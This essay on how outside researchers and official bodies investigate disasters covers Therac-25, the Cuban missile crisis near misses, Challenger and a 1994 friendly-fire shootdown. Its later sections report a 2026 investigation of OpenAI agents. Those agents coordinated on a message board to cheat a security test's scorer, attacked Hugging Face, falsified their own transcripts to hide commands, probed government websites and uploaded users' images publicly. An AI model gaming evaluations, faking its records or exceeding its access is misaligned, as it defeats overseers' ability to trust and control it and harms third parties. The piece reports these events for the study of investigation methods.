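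An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error. A physicist in Chicago found that it made his machine blow fuses whenever new students practised on it. The Therac-20 had separate hardware that stopped the beam, so the error hurt nobody. Leveson and Turner concluded that AECL's decision to rely on software for safety, and its failure to follow up reports of injuries, mattered more than any single coding error. The last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, supports this conclusion because it came from a different software fault, nine months after Hager's discovery.

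Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents as a whole. The article therefore shows that outsiders can do much better than press coverage and scattered correspondence, but not that they would have done better than a competent public inquiry. It also relies on a good deal of inference, because AECL's records of how it developed and tested the software were unavailable. Several lawsuits, including Tyler's, produced testimony, but one settled before lawyers could question the programmer.

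### Rereading the official file

Sagan, a political scientist, found incidents the public had never heard of. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been confused by a satellite that came over the horizon while they were running a test tape of a simulated attack.

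The Pentagon had published a list of 32 nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980, but these two events did not qualify because they were near misses. The armed forces knew about them, since Sagan relied on military logs and witnesses. His contribution was to compare events across commands. He found that alarms and backup systems that officers had added for safety sometimes caused the danger, and that units had reasons to play down their failures.

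Such research requires a lot of patience. Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* describes another request, made by the National Security Archive, a private research group, for the Strategic Air Command's own history of the crisis. The Air Force took more than 13 years to answer the request and five more to deal with the group's appeal, and even then it released the history with cuts.

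Within months of the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission had held televised hearings and published a five-volume report. Vaughan, a sociologist who studied misconduct in organisations, told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the report made the launch look like the work of "amoral, calculating managers". She expected to write about people who broke safety rules to keep to a schedule.

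The Challenger commission had left its working papers to the public. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the numbered documents fill 148 boxes, and there are also transcripts of hearings and staff interviews. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan recalls that her own mistakes led her to find mistakes in the documentary record. For example, the commission had criticised managers for repeatedly waiving a launch restriction. Vaughan also thought this broke the rules until she learned from NASA's procedures that a waiver was an approved way to accept a known risk after a review.

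Vaughan concluded that the managers had largely followed the rules. Over several years, engineers had found damage to the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints, analysed it and judged it acceptable. Each safe flight made the next judgement easier. She called this the normalisation of deviance. If she is right, replacing a few managers would not have prevented another accident, because careful managers could have made the same decision.

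Snook also started from a thorough official file. On 14 April 1994, two Air Force F-15s shot down two Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Investigators faulted the fighter pilots for misidentifying the helicopters and the crew of a radar aircraft for not intervening. They also found that electronic identification had failed and that commanders had not properly included helicopters in their air plans, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 77656*. Congress then had its auditors check whether the investigation had met its objectives (GAO 1997).

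Snook, an Army officer whom friendly fire had once wounded, wanted to know why so many trained people had failed together. He attributed this to "practical drift", the slow separation of what units do from what their written procedures require. The helicopter crews, for instance, routinely kept using a radio frequency and an identification code that were wrong for the area inside Iraq. This had worked for them for a long time, but the F-15 pilots were on another frequency and checking for another code. Investigators had already found most of these facts, and Snook added an explanation of why each unit's habits had seemed reasonable to its members.

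### How METR's account changed

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had to complete their work within weeks, on terms OpenAI set. Their report on the Hugging Face attack is unusually informative about the value of fuller records because its appendix describes what they knew after each visit.

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Nothing with confidence |
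| 5–6 August | About 285 | What kinds of message the agents sent and how they reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Which agents wrote and read the messages, how their joint projects developed, and that some had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete the record was. They drew 100 messages at random from the board the agents had used to communicate and tried to find each one's author in the transcripts. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could match only three to an author. When they repeated the test on the third visit with the fuller set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a particular agent.

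How OpenAI chose the early transcripts probably mattered as much as their number. METR reports that OpenAI had searched for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. For the last set, OpenAI searched for the message board's address. The board turned out to contain several large projects for cheating on a security test, and the attack began in one of them. Someone who read only transcripts selected for the break-in could easily have thought the break-in was the agents' main purpose.

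*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, as writing that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the last visit. For example, the investigators had taken the word "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project, but learned that it was part of the name of an agent that had given other agents hundreds of assignments.

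The investigators also learned that agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained such substitutions, all of which appeared to be small tests. An earlier search for deception had missed them. Investigators of future incidents will therefore have to check whether an agent's transcript is accurate.

The fuller record also changes the explanation of the agents' motive. Jackson and Ford wrote that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had never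 switched on. Nobody could have discovered this without both the agents' reasoning and the test's settings.

METR has weaker evidence for the motive than for the missing check. An AI model classified 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour, labeling about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

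The investigators had more data on the later visit, but they also had more practice, better search methods and far more computing capacity, because OpenAI had raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. It is also hard to tell what they found that OpenAI would have missed, because OpenAI's own report drew partly on their work. Their clearest contribution was the random sample, which showed how much was missing from the first set of transcripts.

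### Tracing agents from outside

Other researchers have studied AI agents without company records. Transluce searched the public internet for traces of agents and found some that seemed to belong to OpenAI. Mediafax, relaying Deutsche Welle, reports that these agents had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to attack a web page of the US Department of Education's civil rights office. Transluce also found unusual activity on sites run by the Justice and Commerce departments and by authorities in five states, but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI.

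Public traces are good evidence that something happened. A post or web request usually has a timestamp, and its text may show what the agent was trying to do. The researchers who rebuilt thousands of deleted posts from the German wiki could measure the scale of the activity and press OpenAI to confirm it. Once the posts were public, a company would find it hard to stay silent.

Traces are much weaker evidence of who ran the agent. Thousands of customers may use the same model, so a correct guess about the model does not identify the operator. An agent may also give a false name or copy one from another agent's message. Outsiders normally cannot see the agent's instructions, so a person who ordered an attack and a company whose test went wrong might leave identical traces on a website. Attempts that left no public trace are missing, so outsiders cannot calculate how often agents misbehave.

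A disclosure by OpenAI shows how much the company's records can add to what outsiders can find. OpenAI identified 53 cases in which its agents had uploaded ChatGPT users' images to hosting services, where anyone with the link could open them. An outsider who found one of these images could not have known that it came from a ChatGPT user. OpenAI could also say that the users' settings had allowed it to use their data to improve its models, and that it had separated the images from their accounts before the uploads. Outsiders cannot check either claim from the images.

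### The case for the official investigators

Official investigators had already found more than admirers of the four classic studies tend to acknowledge. *Voyage Into History* (Harwood, 1986) reports that the Challenger commission said in the first month that the decision to launch may have been flawed. Rogers and Armstrong, its chairman and vice-chairman, later reported why the joint physically failed and how the management structure let safety problems bypass senior managers. Vaughan disagreed with them about why the decision went wrong, but they had identified the joint failure and the flawed decision ten years before her book. In the helicopter case, the Air Force had also identified the main failures within months.

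Outside researchers also read the records already knowing the outcome. A reader who knows that a rubber seal destroyed the shuttle will notice old memos about seals and skip hundreds about other parts that worried engineers just as much. Vaughan told Times Higher Education (*Risk in the rules*) that she relied first on documents written at the time and interviewed people afterwards, because hindsight would distort their memories. This protected against the witnesses' hindsight but only partly against her own, since she still had to choose which documents to read.

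A large incident file can support more than one convincing explanation. An Air Force official familiar with the helicopter investigations said they had identified more than 130 mistakes, and later authors have explained the shootdown in different ways. Snook's idea of practical drift fits the facts well, but he developed it from this case, so the case is not an independent test of it.

The four studies are famous partly because they found something surprising. A book that took five years of archival research and concluded that the official report was right would be hard to sell. The release of the USS *Thresher* files, by contrast, did not overturn the Navy's basic explanation. Nobody has counted how often outside readers end up agreeing with the official explanation.

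There is some evidence that official investigators valued an outsider's work. Vaughan recalls in *NASA Revisited* that the board investigating the 2003 break-up of the shuttle Columbia called her to testify, hired her and had her write a chapter of its report. NASA asked for her advice on changing its organisation only after the report came out. Her book had been in print for seven years by then, so publishing the finding had not been enough to get NASA to act on it.

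### A fairer comparison

To find out what outsiders add, someone would have to choose the incidents before knowing which ones held surprises. A regulator could take a random sample from a developer's complete list of closed cases and give each case to three new teams with equal time and computing power:

1. a second team of the developer's own staff, with the full record
2. an outside team with the full record
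3. an outside team with only the published version

Each team would list the causes and recommend repairs, and judges who did not know who wrote each list would compare the lists with the developer's original report. If the second team did better than the third, the difference would measure the value of the unreleased material. If it also did better than the first, outsiders would be adding something beyond a fresh look. The judges should count false findings as well as true ones, because a team that suggests fifty causes will probably include a real one.

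People judging what caused an aviation or military incident would have to rely largely on opinion, but with AI incidents they could test some of the answers. METR thinks impossible tasks helped to drive the agents towards cheating, and the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the intended way. An experimenter could run the same model on solvable tasks only. If the agents still set up a message board and looked for ways to fool the scorer, the impossible tasks would not be the whole explanation. The experiment is possible only if the developer keeps the model in working order.
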